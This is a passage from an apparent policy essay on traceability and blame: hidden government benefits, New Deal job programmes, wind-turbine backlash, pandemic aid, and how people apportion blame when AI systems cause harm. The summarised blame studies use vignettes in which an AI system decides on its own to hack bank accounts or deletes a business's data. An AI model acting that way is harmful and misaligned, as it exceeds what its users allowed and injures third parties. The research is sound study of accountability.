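These results support the theory less strongly than they appear to. The second step leaves out only income, so only income separates the predicted number of programmes from the other characteristics. Higher income predicts fewer direct programmes and more submerged ones. Both results therefore reflect the same finding, that richer people were more likely to say no than otherwise similar poorer people. The two versions of the model have identical coefficients for ideology, party and political knowledge, as we would expect if they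 were the same model in different forms.

Mettler and Koch assume that income affects the answer only through the programmes people use, and they report that income did not significantly predict the answer by itself. But richer people may also be more likely to think that "social programme" means help for the poor. A comparison of programmes for people on lower incomes is more convincing. About 47% of Earned Income Tax Credit recipients and 43% of recipients of Pell Grants, which help poorer students pay for college, said they had never used a government social programme, compared with only 27% of cash welfare recipients.

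The other explanations also had some support. The survey included four factual questions about politics, such as which office Dick Cheney held. Among people with the same programme use and other characteristics, the predicted chance of saying yes was about 30% for those who got one right and more than 50% for those who got all four right. It was 31% for extreme conservatives and 54% for extreme liberals. Party made no significant difference once the model included ideology. The chance was about 35% for people with a very unfavourable view of welfare and 48% for those with a very favourable view.

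Knowledge and ideology would matter less if people were simply reporting what had happened to them. Mettler and Koch treat the answers as perceptions and note that some people may hear "government social program" as an insult or as a name for help to the poor. They recommend experiments that vary the wording. The political scientists SoRelle and Shanks have since tested such rival explanations.

A good part of the 44.1% may reflect how people describe Social Security rather than what they know about it. In Campbell's account, older Americans defended their pension against threats, which they could hardly have done without knowing that government ran it. Mettler and Koch cite research on activists in the Tea Party, a conservative movement against government spending, who knew that Social Security and Medicare were government programmes but thought of them as rights they had earned.

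It is less clear whether acknowledging government's help changes people's politics. In the 2008 survey, people who acknowledged this help were more likely to favour government health insurance and to oppose privatising Social Security. These relationships weakened when Mettler and Koch controlled for ideology and party. With those controls, the relationship with support for guaranteed coverage, a similar question that specified even if it meant higher taxes, was no longer significant. In an interview about her later book, Mettler told the journalist Thomhave that submerged programmes had no effect on people's views of government. She was surprised that even visible programmes had so little effect.

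### The Earned Income Tax Credit

The Earned Income Tax Credit raises low-paid workers' incomes through their tax refunds. In 2018 it was worth up to $6,431 to a family with children. Mettler accepts that it should be easier to notice than other tax breaks because it arrives in a single large payment.

Shanks-Booth and Mettler (2019) nevertheless found that recipients valued the money but did not credit government for it. Rendleman and Yoder (2024), in *Do Government Benefits Affect Officeholders’ Electoral Fortunes?*, cite this work as evidence that the credit has had muted political effects, and explain that delivering it through a tax refund obscures government's role. However, they also found that governors who introduced state versions of the credit briefly gained votes.

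This is partly because a refund combines the credit with other credits and with any tax the worker overpaid during the year. Laws, a political scientist who ran a free tax clinic in Hartford, Connecticut, found that clients expected a refund about as large as the previous year's but rarely mentioned the credit by name. They did not always know which credits the refund included or how much each was worth. It is probably hard to thank a government for an amount you don't know. People may also see the refund as their own money coming back, which is true of any overpaid tax it includes.

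Private companies also often act as intermediaries between people and government programmes. At least 52% of low-income households pay someone to prepare their tax return, so the person who tells them how much they will receive probably works for a business that treats them as customers.

Laws disputes the idea that the credit is invisible. Many of her clients seemed to see filing a tax return as similar to applying for other benefits. But her clinic belonged to a network of charities that also helped people get food assistance and health care, so its clients may have been unusually likely to connect the credit with other benefits. Her paper was also an early draft based largely on her own observations. By contrast, New America's *Designed for Filing Not for Families* (2025), which draws on a survey of more than 5,000 people and a study of 25 low-income residents of Illinois, concludes that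 tax credits feel disconnected from other government support.

The credit may be even less visible than Mettler's 47.1% suggests. Among the Boston-area recipients in the research behind the Boston Fed's *It's Not Like I'm Poor*, 86% received help from at least one other government programme. If this is typical, many recipients who said yes in 2008 could have been thinking of another programme.

### Hidden benefits and hidden harms

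A survey like Mettler's can show that people do not describe a benefit as coming from government, but by itself it cannot show why. People under-report even visible benefits. Researchers who compared a large US government survey with New York State's records found that the survey had missed 40% of food stamp recipients.

The general question also did not mention politicians. In Arnold's terms, it covers the link between an effect and government, but not the link between government and the politicians responsible. Some of the people who said yes presumably could not have named anyone who voted for the programme.

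Mettler's results do not apply directly to AI, because she measured hidden benefits and the loss of human control would be a hidden harm. She could measure the acknowledgement gap because she had a list of 21 named programmes, and most people could remember whether they had used each one. Nobody has a similar list of the permissive decisions that have affected a particular person. Asking people whether AI has ever made a decision about them would not replace such a list, because they could report only what they had noticed.

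People may be better at tracing harms to government than benefits. If Weaver is right that voters are more sensitive to losses than to gains, someone who never wondered why her tax bill was low might well ask why it had gone up. But a patient whose insurer uses AI to refuse her claim will probably be angry with the insurer, even if government failed to regulate how insurers use AI.

Laws describes a case in which people could have noticed losing a hidden benefit. In January 2019, during a long government shutdown, the tax authority had sent home 90% of its staff, but the Trump administration announced that it would still pay tax refunds. This went against previous practice and may have been illegal, and critics called it political. The average refund the previous February had been more than $3,000. Many of the people waiting for a refund could not have listed the credits it contained, but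 they would have noticed if it hadn't come, and the shutdown was on the news every night.

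## Experiments on credit and blame

At her tax clinic, Laws saw that clients rarely mentioned the credits in their refunds, but she could not change one feature of a refund to see whether their opinions changed. Survey experiments allow this, but few researchers had used them to study traceability. Hamel noted in 2024 that empirical work had largely neglected to test whether traceability changes a policy's effects.

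### Legislators and voters

Arnold claimed that legislators consider whether voters could trace an effect to them, and that voters act on the effects they do trace. Researchers can test these claims separately. The preprint *The effect of policy traceability on legislative incentives* reports two survey experiments on which policies legislators and members of the public preferred. The policies differed in several ways, including two kinds of traceability.

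Policy traceability, the kind Arnold had in mind, is whether voters can connect a policy's effects to what legislators did. Problem traceability is whether they can connect the problem itself to what politicians did. Suppose a river floods a town. Residents could blame their politicians if the legislature had cut the budget for maintaining the flood walls, but they would have less reason to if record rainfall overwhelmed walls in good repair. The legislature's response can also be easy or hard to trace. Residents would probably connect new flood walls with the vote to build them, but few would connect a slightly cheaper insurance policy with a change in the rules for insurers.

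Legislators responded to both kinds of traceability, while prospective voters were indifferent to both. The two groups had similar preferences on the other features of the policies. If the voters had answered carelessly, or if legislators had different tastes in policy in general, we would expect the groups to differ on those features as well.

The result for legislators supports Arnold's first claim. Arnold and Pierson could show that politicians wrote laws that obscured responsibility, but they had to infer the motive. A legislator is unlikely to tell an interviewer that she prefers policies nobody can trace to her. A survey that varies several features of a policy at once lets her reveal such a preference without stating it. But the experiments do not show that fear of voters is the reason. She may be more worried about journalists and rivals in her own party, or she may think that clear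 responsibility makes for better government. Expressing a preference in a survey is also easier than casting a vote in Congress while lobbyists and party leaders are watching.

Arnold's account focuses on policies and their effects, so the finding about problem traceability adds to it. A politician whom voters blame for a problem has a strong reason to fix it. She may also have a reason to keep quiet, since a bill to repair the flood walls would remind voters that she let them decay. She has neither reason if nobody connects the problem to her. If AI systems entered government through hundreds of separate purchases, legislators would probably feel less pressure to deal with the resulting problems than if they had chosen the systems in one recorded vote.

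The result for voters is harder to interpret. Arnold's voter looks back at something that has already happened to her, while voters in a survey judge policies that have not yet affected them. Someone reading about a flood insurance plan will want to know whether it would work and what it would cost, but has little reason to ask whether she could find out whom to blame if it failed. Voters who are indifferent to tracing blame in a survey could therefore still be angry later.

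But the result does count against the idea that voters will insist on traceable policies. A legislator apparently loses no public support by choosing the version of a bill that hides her part in it. If legislators care about traceability and voters don't, the pressure to keep responsibility clear has to come from instigators, courts or the legislators themselves.

Voters respond to politicians' records when a researcher shows them the records. Papp (2026), in *Asymmetric Accountability*, ran a conjoint experiment with nationally representative samples in France, Hungary, Ireland, Italy and Poland. In a conjoint experiment, people judge invented profiles whose features vary at random, so the researcher can estimate how much each feature matters. Papp's profiles varied in four kinds of responsiveness, including on policy and in service to constituents. Voters punished legislators who did worse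 than their peers more than they rewarded legislators who did better by the same amount. Weaver based his theory of blame avoidance on this asymmetry. Unlike Papp's participants, real voters would first have to work out how their representative compares with the others.

### Why people do not acknowledge government help

Mettler's 2008 survey left open why so many people who had used government programmes said they had not. SoRelle and Shanks (2024), in *The policy acknowledgement gap*, sort the possible reasons into delivery, definition and desirability. Delivery is Mettler's explanation, that the way help arrives hides government's part in it. The other two are familiar objections to her explanation. People may not count a tax deduction as a social programme (definition), or may not want to say that they take government help (desirability).

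These explanations lead to different predictions about what would change a person's answer. Telling her that government bears the cost should help if the problem is how the programme is delivered, and listing what counts as a social programme should help if the problem is how she defines the term. Neither should help much if she already knows the answer and dislikes giving it.

SoRelle and Shanks tested the explanations with survey experiments and found evidence that more than one of them applies. They also found a partisan gap in how readily people acknowledge using government programmes, which appeared under a variety of conditions and persisted despite treatments designed to minimise it. They connect this gap with the belief that Americans divide into "makers", who pay for government, and "takers", who live off it.

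This may not conflict with Mettler and Koch's finding that party made no significant difference once they controlled for ideology. Conservatives are mostly Republicans and liberals mostly Democrats, so in a statistical model that includes both ideology and party, ideology can account for much of the difference that a simple comparison of the parties would show.

The gap's persistence matters more for traceability than its label. If people failed to acknowledge government help only because nobody had told them about it, good information would close the gap. SoRelle and Shanks's result suggests that some people will resist a correct account of what government did. An instigator who explains that a harm came from a government decision could meet the same resistance, especially among supporters of the party that made the decision. Supporters of the other party would presumably be willing to believe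 the instigator. This is an inference, because SoRelle and Shanks studied whether people acknowledge benefits, not whom they blame for harms.

Other researchers doubt that tax breaks are hidden at all. According to the Russell Sage Foundation's description of their book, Ellis and Faricy find that citizens are well aware of these subsidies and support them out of economic self-interest. They also find that many people consider those who benefit from tax breaks more deserving than those who use direct programmes. Similarly, in experiments in *Public Attitudes Toward Social Spending in the United States*, support for otherwise identical programmes was generally higher when they were described as tax breaks than as direct spending.

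If Ellis and Faricy are right, a politician could have trouble getting credit for the mortgage deduction even from homeowners who know where it comes from, so telling homeowners about its source would not change much.

### What happens when researchers tell people about hidden benefits

Mettler also tested how information affects people's opinions. *Revealing the Submerged State* describes a web-based experiment that she ran with the political scientist Matt Guardino. Participants first said whether they supported the mortgage interest deduction, then answered questions about sports and entertainment meant to distract them. Next they read a short explanation of the deduction, with a graph, and gave their opinion again.

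According to the news site Truthout, one group read only an explanation of what the deduction is, while the other also read that most of the benefit in 2005 went to households with incomes of $100,000 or more. The experiment also covered two other tax breaks, including a credit for people who save for retirement.

In an experiment reported in *Revealing the “Hidden welfare state”*, Guardino and Mettler (2020) found that learning the basic design and rationale of a tax break tended to increase support for it. Learning who gained reduced support for the two policies that favour people with high incomes, one of which was the mortgage deduction, and increased support for the policy that helps people on low incomes.

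So two true statements about the same policy can move opinion in opposite directions. Something similar could happen with AI. A welfare agency might announce that software now sorts its claims so that most people are paid sooner, while a campaigner might point out that the software sends disabled claimants to the back of the queue. The statement people hear would affect whether they see anything to blame the government for.

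Information also made people more likely to have an opinion, which makes it harder to say whether support rose or fell. Suppose 40 out of 100 people favour a tax break, 20 oppose it and 40 have no opinion. After reading about it, 48 are in favour, 42 are against and 10 have no opinion. The number of supporters has risen, but their share of those with an opinion has fallen from two-thirds to just over half.

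Mettler concludes that people would hold different opinions if they regularly heard about such policies. The experiment makes this plausible, but participants answered soon after reading a single message, and nobody argued the other side. In a real campaign, estate agents and builders would defend the mortgage deduction. The text about the deduction told people what the policy did and who gained, which covers the early links in Arnold's chain, but it named no politician. A participant who turned against the deduction would still not have known which politicians to punish.

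### Blame when an AI system carries out the harm

The programmes in these experiments are laws that legislators passed. When an AI system causes harm, people can also blame the system, the person using it or the company that built it. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, ran five studies of how people choose among them. They recruited British and American participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. The first study had 50 participants and the others about 160 each.

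Participants read a short story in which somebody hacks into bank accounts and people lose money. The stories differed in who set the goal and who decided how to reach it. Participants then rated each party from 0 to 100 on how much it caused the outcome, how much blame it deserved and how well it could have foreseen what happened. The table shows the average blame ratings from the second and third studies, with roughly 50 to 80 people in each row.

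| Story | Blame for the person | Blame for the AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Person tells AI system to hack banks, and it does | 87 | 47 |
| Person asks AI system for money, and it decides to hack banks | 50 | 74 |
| AI system sets its own goal and decides to hack banks | 49 | 73 |
| AI system tells person to hack banks, and the person does | 87 | 57 |
| AI system asks person for money, and the person decides to hack banks | 94 | 26 |

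The person's blame falls from 87 to 50 when the AI system chooses the method, but her intentions also differ between the two stories. In the first, she orders a crime, and in the second, she asks for something innocent. The drop is therefore not clear evidence that delegation protects people. Among people who meant to break into the banks, the one who had a machine do it received 87 and the one who did it herself received 94. That difference is small, and the two figures come from separate studies.

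A public official who buys an AI system is more like the user who asks for money. She sets a lawful goal, such as finding overpaid benefits, and the system or its designers decide how to pursue it. If people judge her as they judged that user, they would blame her moderately, and less than the system. Participants' written explanations for the first study suggest why, since about a quarter mentioned intention or foreseeability and a fifth mentioned autonomy. People might therefore blame an official more than the user in the story if she had been warned about the software.

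In the fourth study, Carro and Lagnado added the company that developed the AI system. In one version, the company found in testing that the system could attack banks and released it anyway to beat its competitors. In the other, the company skipped the tests. Participants considered the company a major cause in both versions, although it was far removed from the theft. Including the company lowered their ratings of the user but hardly changed their ratings of the AI system.

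The fifth study divided the AI system into a language model, which planned the theft, and a tool that carried it out. The user did nothing different, but when she only asked for money, her average blame was 28, compared with 50 when the story described a single system, and her rating as a cause fell from 51 to 25. The participants were about eight years older on average than those in the second study, which could explain some of the difference. But if the effect is real, a detailed account of a harm could reduce the blame placed on an official who had a part in it. For example, a news report on a failed benefits system might name the agency, a consultancy, a software firm and the company that trained the model. These names would help readers understand what happened, but each might take some of the blame off the minister.

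Studies disagree on whether people judge machines more harshly than humans. Carro and Lagnado's participants gave the AI system a score of 74 for deciding to hack the banks and a person 94 for the same decision. RAND's *Assessing and Suing an Algorithm*, which covers employment and unemployment decisions, reports evidence that people judged algorithms more harshly, an effect it calls an "algorithmic penalty". Carro and Lagnado also cite earlier studies in which people blamed self-driving cars more than human drivers, and one in which they blamed a robot less than a person or company for the same farming decision.

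### Where blame goes when the AI system cannot bear it

Voters cannot remove an AI system from office, so it matters where people direct the blame they would otherwise place on one. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 Americans to act as jurors, each considering two of four cases in which generative AI played a part in harm. In one case, an editor gave an author's unpublished manuscript to an AI system and the contents leaked. In another, an AI system deleted a business's data.

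The jurors first divided the fault among the victim, the user, the company that deployed the AI system and the system itself. About 36% of them assigned fault to the AI system in at least one case. Whether jurors did so was hardly related to how much they thought the AI systems they used every day could plan or feel. One juror gave the system that deleted the data 65% of the fault and the company none, reasoning that the company had not been directly involved in the deletion. Another replied, in effect, that the system could only do what the company's settings allowed.

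The researchers then told the jurors that an AI system is not a legal person and cannot bear fault, and asked them to divide the fault again. Three jurors who had given identical answers in the manuscript case each changed their answers differently.

| | Victim | Company | User | AI system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three jurors at first | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| First juror, afterwards | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
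| Second juror, afterwards | 12% | 47% | 41% | – |
| Third juror, afterwards | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

The first juror moved the AI system's whole 15% to the company. The second kept the other three parties' shares in roughly the same proportions as before. The third reduced the company's share and gave more to the author and the editor. Nguyen and colleagues call it blame leakage when the AI system's share goes to the victim or user instead of the company.

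Of the verdicts that had blamed the AI system, 73% showed leakage if the company should have absorbed the system's whole share of the blame. The figure drops to 27% if jurors should only have kept the remaining shares in proportion, as the second juror did. Which figure to use depends on a moral judgment about who should answer for a machine.

None of the parties was a public official, so we don't know whether an official would have received some of the blame. Elections also have no judge to tell people that a machine cannot bear fault, so voters who blame an AI system can keep blaming it. Still, about three-quarters of the verdicts assigned the system no fault to begin with, which suggests that many people look for a responsible human or company without prompting.

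### Officials who rely on an algorithm

The closest test of an official's position comes from experiments in 2021 and 2022, before ChatGPT made AI systems familiar to the public, which Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy (2024) reported in *The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-makers*. Some scholars had worried that officials would use algorithms to avoid blame. Others had worried that officials would be afraid to overrule an algorithm because they would look reckless if they turned out to be wrong.

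In the first study, about 2,800 Americans read about a judge who grants probation to a repeat drunk driver, who then kills a pedestrian. The judge decided alone in some versions and, in others, followed or rejected advice from an algorithm, a probation officer or both. Participants rated how much they blamed the judge.

On a 100-point scale, participants blamed the judge about 9 points more for following an algorithm that recommended probation than for deciding alone, and about 6 points more for rejecting an algorithm's advice to imprison the driver. Whether the advice came from an algorithm or a person made no significant difference. Participants also blamed the algorithm when it had been wrong, but they did not blame the judge any less. A second study with 1,423 people found smaller differences, which were not statistically significant.

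These effects are small, and the experiment detected no effect on whether people would vote for the judge. The safest conclusion is that the algorithm neither protected the judge nor did much additional damage. The second study gave some evidence that people who blamed a judge for following the algorithm thought the judge should have relied more on personal judgement. One participant commented, "they hold the office".

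The judge in this story is easy to blame, because there is one judge, one driver and one death, and the judge had the final word. Suppose instead that a minister approves software that decides 200,000 claims a year, most of which no official reads. Some people would see this as a worse failure to exercise judgement than following bad advice once, while others would see the minister, who decided no particular claim, as too remote to blame. Carro and Lagnado's users and developers, the companies in the mock trials and the judge each resemble the minister in some respects, but none of the experiments included a politician who had permitted other people to delegate.

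Officials may expect protection from blame that the public does not give them. Ozer and colleagues cite research by Albright on bail in Kentucky, where a lenient recommendation from an algorithm made a lenient decision about 50% more likely in marginal cases. Albright attributes this to judges expecting less blame for a mistake if they had followed the recommendation. If that is correct, judges changed their decisions because they expected a protection that hardly appeared in Ozer and colleagues' experiments. The preprint on legislators found a similar mismatch, in that politicians responded to traceability and prospective voters did not.

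### What participants did not have to find out

The AI experiments share a limit with many of the retrospective voting experiments that Hart and Matthews found, because the researchers gave participants facts they would otherwise have had to work out. Carro and Lagnado described each party's contribution explicitly so that nobody would doubt what had happened. Ozer and colleagues told people what the algorithm had recommended and what the judge had decided. Nguyen and colleagues taught their jurors the legal tests for fault and gave them a one-line description of each relevant fact. These choices make sense for studying how people assign blame once they have the facts, but they leave out the earlier links in Arnold's chain.

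Someone who loses a benefit because of a badly designed AI system gets a letter from a local office. The letter may not mention the system and is very unlikely to mention the official who approved the purchase. Suppose 60% of people would blame that official if they knew the whole story, but only 12% ever learn it. Then about 7% would blame the official on the basis of the facts, whereas an experiment in which everyone heard the story would yield 60%.

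Many people miss details even with the story in front of them. In Ozer and colleagues' first sample, 923 of 1,500 respondents passed the attention checks, and in their second study 1,423 of 3,656 did. Ozer and colleagues analysed only the answers of those who passed, which is a normal precaution, but voters also include people who don't pay attention.

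## Election results after visible and hidden policies

Studies of real elections include inattentive voters whom nobody has briefed. But researchers can't assign policies at random, so they compare places that got more of a policy with places that got less.

### Two New Deal job programmes

During the Great Depression, Franklin Roosevelt's government created jobs in two ways. The Public Works Administration (PWA), started in 1933, paid private contractors to build things like schools, hospitals and dams. The Works Progress Administration (WPA), started in 1935, hired unemployed people directly. By 1939 the two had spent $12 billion, equal to about 13% of that year's GDP. Most Democrats in Congress voted to fund both and most Republicans voted against, so anyone who traced a job to either programme would have known which party to credit.

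Hamel compared the WPA and the PWA to test whether traceability matters. A man who wanted a WPA job applied at a local relief agency, where government staff interviewed him about his need and fitness for the work. If they accepted him, the WPA sent him a notice, put him to work and paid him every week with a US Treasury cheque. A bricklayer building a PWA school got both his job and his pay from a construction firm.

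Most people whose wages depended on the PWA did not work on its building sites. Only about 35% of its money paid for labour on site. The rest bought materials, which supported jobs in mills and factories. The PWA estimated that every two hours of work on site supported about five hours elsewhere. Its officials admitted in a 1939 report that factory workers "had no way of knowing that their wages were paid in PWA dollars". If Arnold is right, the WPA should have won votes for the Democrats, but the PWA should not have.

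Hamel could not find out how individual workers voted, so he used county results from the eight presidential elections between 1916 and 1944, along with each programme's spending per person in each county. The median county received about $34 per person from the WPA and $10 from the PWA. Counties that received a lot from one programme were barely more likely to receive a lot from the other, which makes it easier to separate the two programmes' effects.

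Difference-in-differences compares the change in the Democratic share of the vote in high-spending counties with the change in low-spending counties. Comparing only their shares after 1935 would be misleading, because the high-spending counties might always have been more Democratic. Suppose the Democratic share rose from an average of 50% before the programme to 62% afterwards in a high-spending county, and from 46% to 57% in a low-spending county in the same state. The gains are 12 and 11 points, so the estimated effect of the programme is one point. Subtracting one gain from the other removes the four-point gap that already existed and the effect of Roosevelt's general popularity, which lifted both counties.

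This works only if the two counties would have changed by the same amount without the programme, an assumption called parallel trends. High-spending and low-spending counties did move together before 1936. But in the 1930s cities, immigrants, Black voters and the poor were moving towards the Democrats, and the programmes' money tended to go where these voters lived. A city could have received a lot of PWA money and become more Democratic for other reasons. Hamel therefore also compared each county only with counties in the same state that had similar Black, urban, unemployed and foreign-born populations in 1930.

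The table converts his estimates into the percentage-point change in the Democratic vote share when a programme's spending per person doubles.

| Comparison | WPA | PWA |
|---|---|---|
| All US counties | 1.2 | 0.4 |
| US counties with similar populations | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| California school building, compared with 1916–1932 | 0.9 | 0.0 |
| California school building, compared with 1932 alone | 1.3 | 0.4 |

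The apparent PWA effect almost disappears once Hamel compares similar counties, while the WPA effect shrinks but remains statistically significant. Increasing a county's WPA spending from $10 per person (the 10th percentile) to $89 (the 90th percentile) raised the Democratic share by about 1.46 points.

That gain is modest for such a large programme. Nearly a quarter of American families relied on WPA wages at some time. If the share of families relying on them was 30 points higher in the high-spending county (an invented figure), a gain of 1.46 points would mean that about one in twenty of those extra families changed its vote. Many of the others may already have been Democrats. Some of their neighbours may have turned against the party, since Americans routinely named the WPA their least favourite New Deal programme and joked that its initials stood for "We Poke Along".

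Hamel ruled out several other explanations. Counties with more WPA money did not have faster growth in bank deposits, his main measure of the local economy, so voters were probably not just rewarding the party for good times. In California, proposed spending on WPA projects that the government rejected had no effect on votes. Turnout did not rise with spending, which suggests that the programme changed people's minds more than it brought new voters to the polls.

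The WPA also helped Democratic candidates for governor, especially where a Republican held the office. It helped them much less in the South, where many state Democrats were hostile to the New Deal. Voters apparently distinguished to some extent between Democrats who supported the programme and those who did not.

### How far the comparison can go

The two programmes differed in who got the jobs as well as in who paid the wages. The WPA took nearly all its workers from the relief rolls, and 77% of them were unskilled. On PWA projects, skilled workers received about 62% of the wages. Someone who had been living on relief may have felt more grateful for a job than a carpenter who expected to find another one.

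This is why Hamel looked separately at school building in California. Only 53% of WPA workers on public buildings were unskilled, so the WPA's workforce on these projects was more like the PWA's. His research assistants identified the WPA's school projects from 9,791 index cards. The PWA spent about twice as much as the WPA on Californian schools, so a lack of money can't explain why the PWA won no votes there. The pattern matches the national one, but with only 58 counties in California, the difference between the two programmes was not statistically significant, and the WPA's own effect was significant only in the comparison with 1932.

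A harder problem is that PWA money also supported workers in other counties and states. The bridges over San Francisco Bay used steel from Colorado and Pennsylvania, and a grateful Pennsylvania steelworker's vote would not have shown up in San Francisco's results. Hamel tried to allow for this by counting only the 35% of PWA money that paid for labour on site. But he had no separate figure for each county, so he had to apply the same percentage everywhere. That leaves the counties in the same order as before, so we learn very little from the check.

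Hamel's results are also weaker when he divides counties into those above and below the national average for spending, and most of the effect appears in the counties that received the most. County results also cannot prove that the people who changed their votes were the people with WPA jobs. Despite these limits, which Hamel acknowledges, his study is the most direct test of Arnold's theory in real elections because it includes a hidden policy as well as a visible one.

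### A hidden credit that still won votes

Recipients of the Earned Income Tax Credit seldom attribute it to government, so Hamel's evidence implies that it should win no votes. Rendleman and Yoder tested this using state versions of the credit, most of which pay a family a fixed percentage of its federal credit. A state that paid 10% would have added $643 to the largest federal credit in 2018.

One study compared counties in states that adopted a credit with counties in states that had not, using elections for governor from 1990 to 2018. Over the whole period, the party of the governor who enacted the credit had no detectable gain. The simplest model's estimate was consistent with anything from a loss of 4.2 points to a gain of 2.9. However, the governor's party did about 9.9 points better one year after the credit began, with a margin of error from 4.6 to 15.3 points. The advantage then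 fell to zero.

The 9.9-point gain seems implausibly large. If one voter in five claimed the credit, half of all claimants would have had to switch to the governor's party to produce it, and people who qualify for the credit are less likely than others to vote. The gain could also come largely from a few unusual contests. Most governors serve four-year terms, and based on the adoption dates that Rendleman and Yoder list, only about five states elected a governor the year after adopting the credit: Massachusetts, Indiana, New Jersey, Ohio and South Carolina.

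Their survey evidence, which does not depend on so few elections, shows that approval of the governor rose by about 5 points on a 100-point scale among people who qualified for the credit after a state adopted one. The estimate uses nearly 37,000 eligible respondents between 2008 and 2018, although only five states, all with Democratic governors, adopted a credit in a way the survey could detect. So people probably did give governors some reward, and the question is how they came to do so for a benefit that is supposed to be invisible.

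When a tax credit is new, the governor can announce it, and a family's refund is suddenly larger than it was the year before. After a few years, the family expects the larger refund and the governor no longer promotes the credit. This would explain why the electoral reward faded.

Some states and cities require that people who may qualify for the federal credit receive a notice about it. Approval of the governor rose by about 8 points among eligible people in places with such a law and by about 1 point elsewhere. Rendleman and Yoder conclude that the notices helped people trace the benefit. But among people who did not qualify, approval rose by about 9 points with such a law and zero without one, although this estimate is less certain. A notice about a tax credit should not affect people who can't claim it, so the states with these laws may have differed in other ways, such as how much their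 governors talked about helping low-paid workers.

Governors who enacted more generous credits gained slightly more votes, with a typical increase in generosity worth about 0.3 points. Eligible people's approval also rose more where the credit was larger, while ineligible people's did not, as we would expect if people were responding to the money. The size of the benefit can't explain why the PWA won no votes, though, because a year's wages were worth far more to a family than a state tax credit.

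A state credit has a single responsible politician, the governor who signed it into law. Eligible people did not become more favourable to the president or their member of the House after their state adopted a credit, so they seem to have identified the right office. But Roosevelt was just as easy to identify with the PWA, which won him no votes.

The governor's party gained most where a Republican enacted the credit and many people claimed it. Low-paid workers may have expected Democrats to raise their incomes, and so changed their view of the governor's party more when a Republican did. Of the five states that voted in the year after adoption, four had adopted the credit under a Republican, so it is difficult to separate the effect of the credit being new from the effect of an unexpected party enacting it.

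Publicity seems the best of these explanations. A factory worker whose wages came from the PWA had nobody to tell him so, while a governor with a new tax credit had good reason to publicize it. Publicity may therefore substitute for a visible design for one election. The tax credit's effect did not last, but the WPA's did, and Hamel still found it in 1944, the year after the programme closed. In both studies, a hidden benefit won few votes over the longer run.

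### Turbines near home

Governments get blame as well as credit. In 2009 the Canadian province of Ontario adopted an ambitious clean energy policy that did not let communities refuse wind projects. Developers put the turbines where the wind was strong, which had little to do with local politics. Stokes used this as a natural experiment in *Electoral Backlash against Climate Policy*, comparing how people near the turbines voted with how they would have been expected to vote without them.

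The governing party lost between 4% and 10% of the vote near the turbines, depending on the statistical method. The effect extended to people living 3 km away. Voters punished the provincial government, which was responsible for the policy, but not the federal government. This is unusually good evidence of tracing, because people who were simply annoyed might have voted against whichever politicians were up for election next.

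Conditions in Ontario, however, were close to ideal for tracing a policy to the government responsible. Wind turbines are enormous, they go up on a particular date, and the people living near them can talk to one another. Because the province had taken away the local veto, people also knew which level of government to blame. Most of the public favoured action on climate change, but those supporters were spread across the province and each gained little, while opponents lived and voted in the same places. In *Electoral Backlash against Climate Policy*, Stokes calls the result "spatially distorted signalling", meaning that politicians hear more opposition from the losers than the balance of public opinion would justify.

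A study of the United States seems to contradict this. Urpelainen and Zhang (2016), in *Electoral Backlash or Positive Reinforcement?*, examined elections to the House of Representatives from 2004 to 2012 in 287 districts, 104 of which had turbines by the end. They used the fact that, as wind power became cheaper, construction grew faster in windy districts than in others. Turbines made no difference to the vote share of sitting members, although the estimate was imprecise. Democratic candidates gained about 1.7 points for every 100 megawatts of new capacity, and Republicans lost about 2.1. (The abstract of the paper puts the Democratic gain at 2 to 3 points.)

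Urpelainen and Zhang do not think they have refuted Stokes, and simple arithmetic supports them. If 2,500 of a district's 250,000 voters live within 3 km of a turbine and a tenth of them turn against their representative, she loses 250 votes, or 0.1% of the total, which is too few for a study of whole districts to detect. Meanwhile, people across the district may benefit from construction work or from rent that developers pay to landowners, or may simply like wind power.

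Members of the House do not decide where turbines go, and much of the encouragement for wind power came from state rules and a federal tax credit. A voter who blamed her own representative for a turbine would therefore usually have been blaming the wrong person. Voters in these districts seem instead to have connected turbines with the party that supported them. The parties made this easy, since in a 2012 Senate vote on extending the tax credit, all but four Democrats voted in favour and no Republican did. A voter can act on this connection without knowing who caused a turbine to be built, as long as she knows which party is likely to build more.

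This judgement differs from the one Arnold described and may be more demanding in some ways, because it requires people to look ahead. The evidence for it comes from a working paper and depends on the assumption that windy districts were not becoming more Democratic for other reasons. The populations of windy districts grew slightly faster and had a slightly smaller white share, but the results stayed the same when Urpelainen and Zhang controlled for these differences.

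### Credit for money that somebody else provided

In 2022 Tony Evers, the Democratic governor of Wisconsin, won re-election by 51% to 48%. During the campaign year he often reminded voters of the federal pandemic money he had secured and spent. One typical press release announced another $30 million for childcare providers under the CARES Act, a relief law Congress passed in 2020. Evers had no vote on that law or the other relief laws.

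Clemens, Payson and Veuger (2024), in *Aid for Incumbents*, studied whether the nearly $1 trillion that Congress gave state and local governments in four laws helped incumbent politicians. Simply comparing states would be unreliable, because states in trouble may have received more aid, and their trouble could also have reduced support for incumbents. The paper therefore used differences in congressional representation. Every state has two senators regardless of its size, and small states used their extra weight to get more money per person. Each additional member of Congress per million residents brought about $1,000 more aid per resident. Wyoming has about 5.2 members per million people and California about 1.4, so we would expect Wyoming to have received nearly $4,000 more per person.

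In the 131 statewide elections for governor, the Senate and the House between 2020 and 2022, every extra $1,000 per resident added about 3 points to the incumbent party's vote share, after adjusting for its previous result. Before the pandemic, incumbents in the favoured states already had an advantage of about 1 point, which was not statistically significant. Clemens and colleagues compared the two periods directly and found an additional advantage of roughly 2 points or slightly more during the pandemic.

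They estimate that incumbent parties would have won 80% of these elections if every state had received as little as California did. Incumbent parties actually won 90%, compared with 81% before the pandemic. An effect of 3 points per $1,000 would give an incumbent in Wyoming about 11 points more than one in California, which is large enough to raise some suspicion. The result doesn't depend on any single state, but the paper had not gone through peer review.

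Governors gained more than senators, although it was the senators who had voted on the aid. In ordinary times, if anything, legislators benefit more from a small state's extra weight in Congress. Attorneys general, secretaries of state and lieutenant governors also did substantially better in states that received more aid, but state legislative election results did not change. News coverage may be part of the explanation, because articles that mentioned the relief laws were much more likely to refer to governors than to senators.

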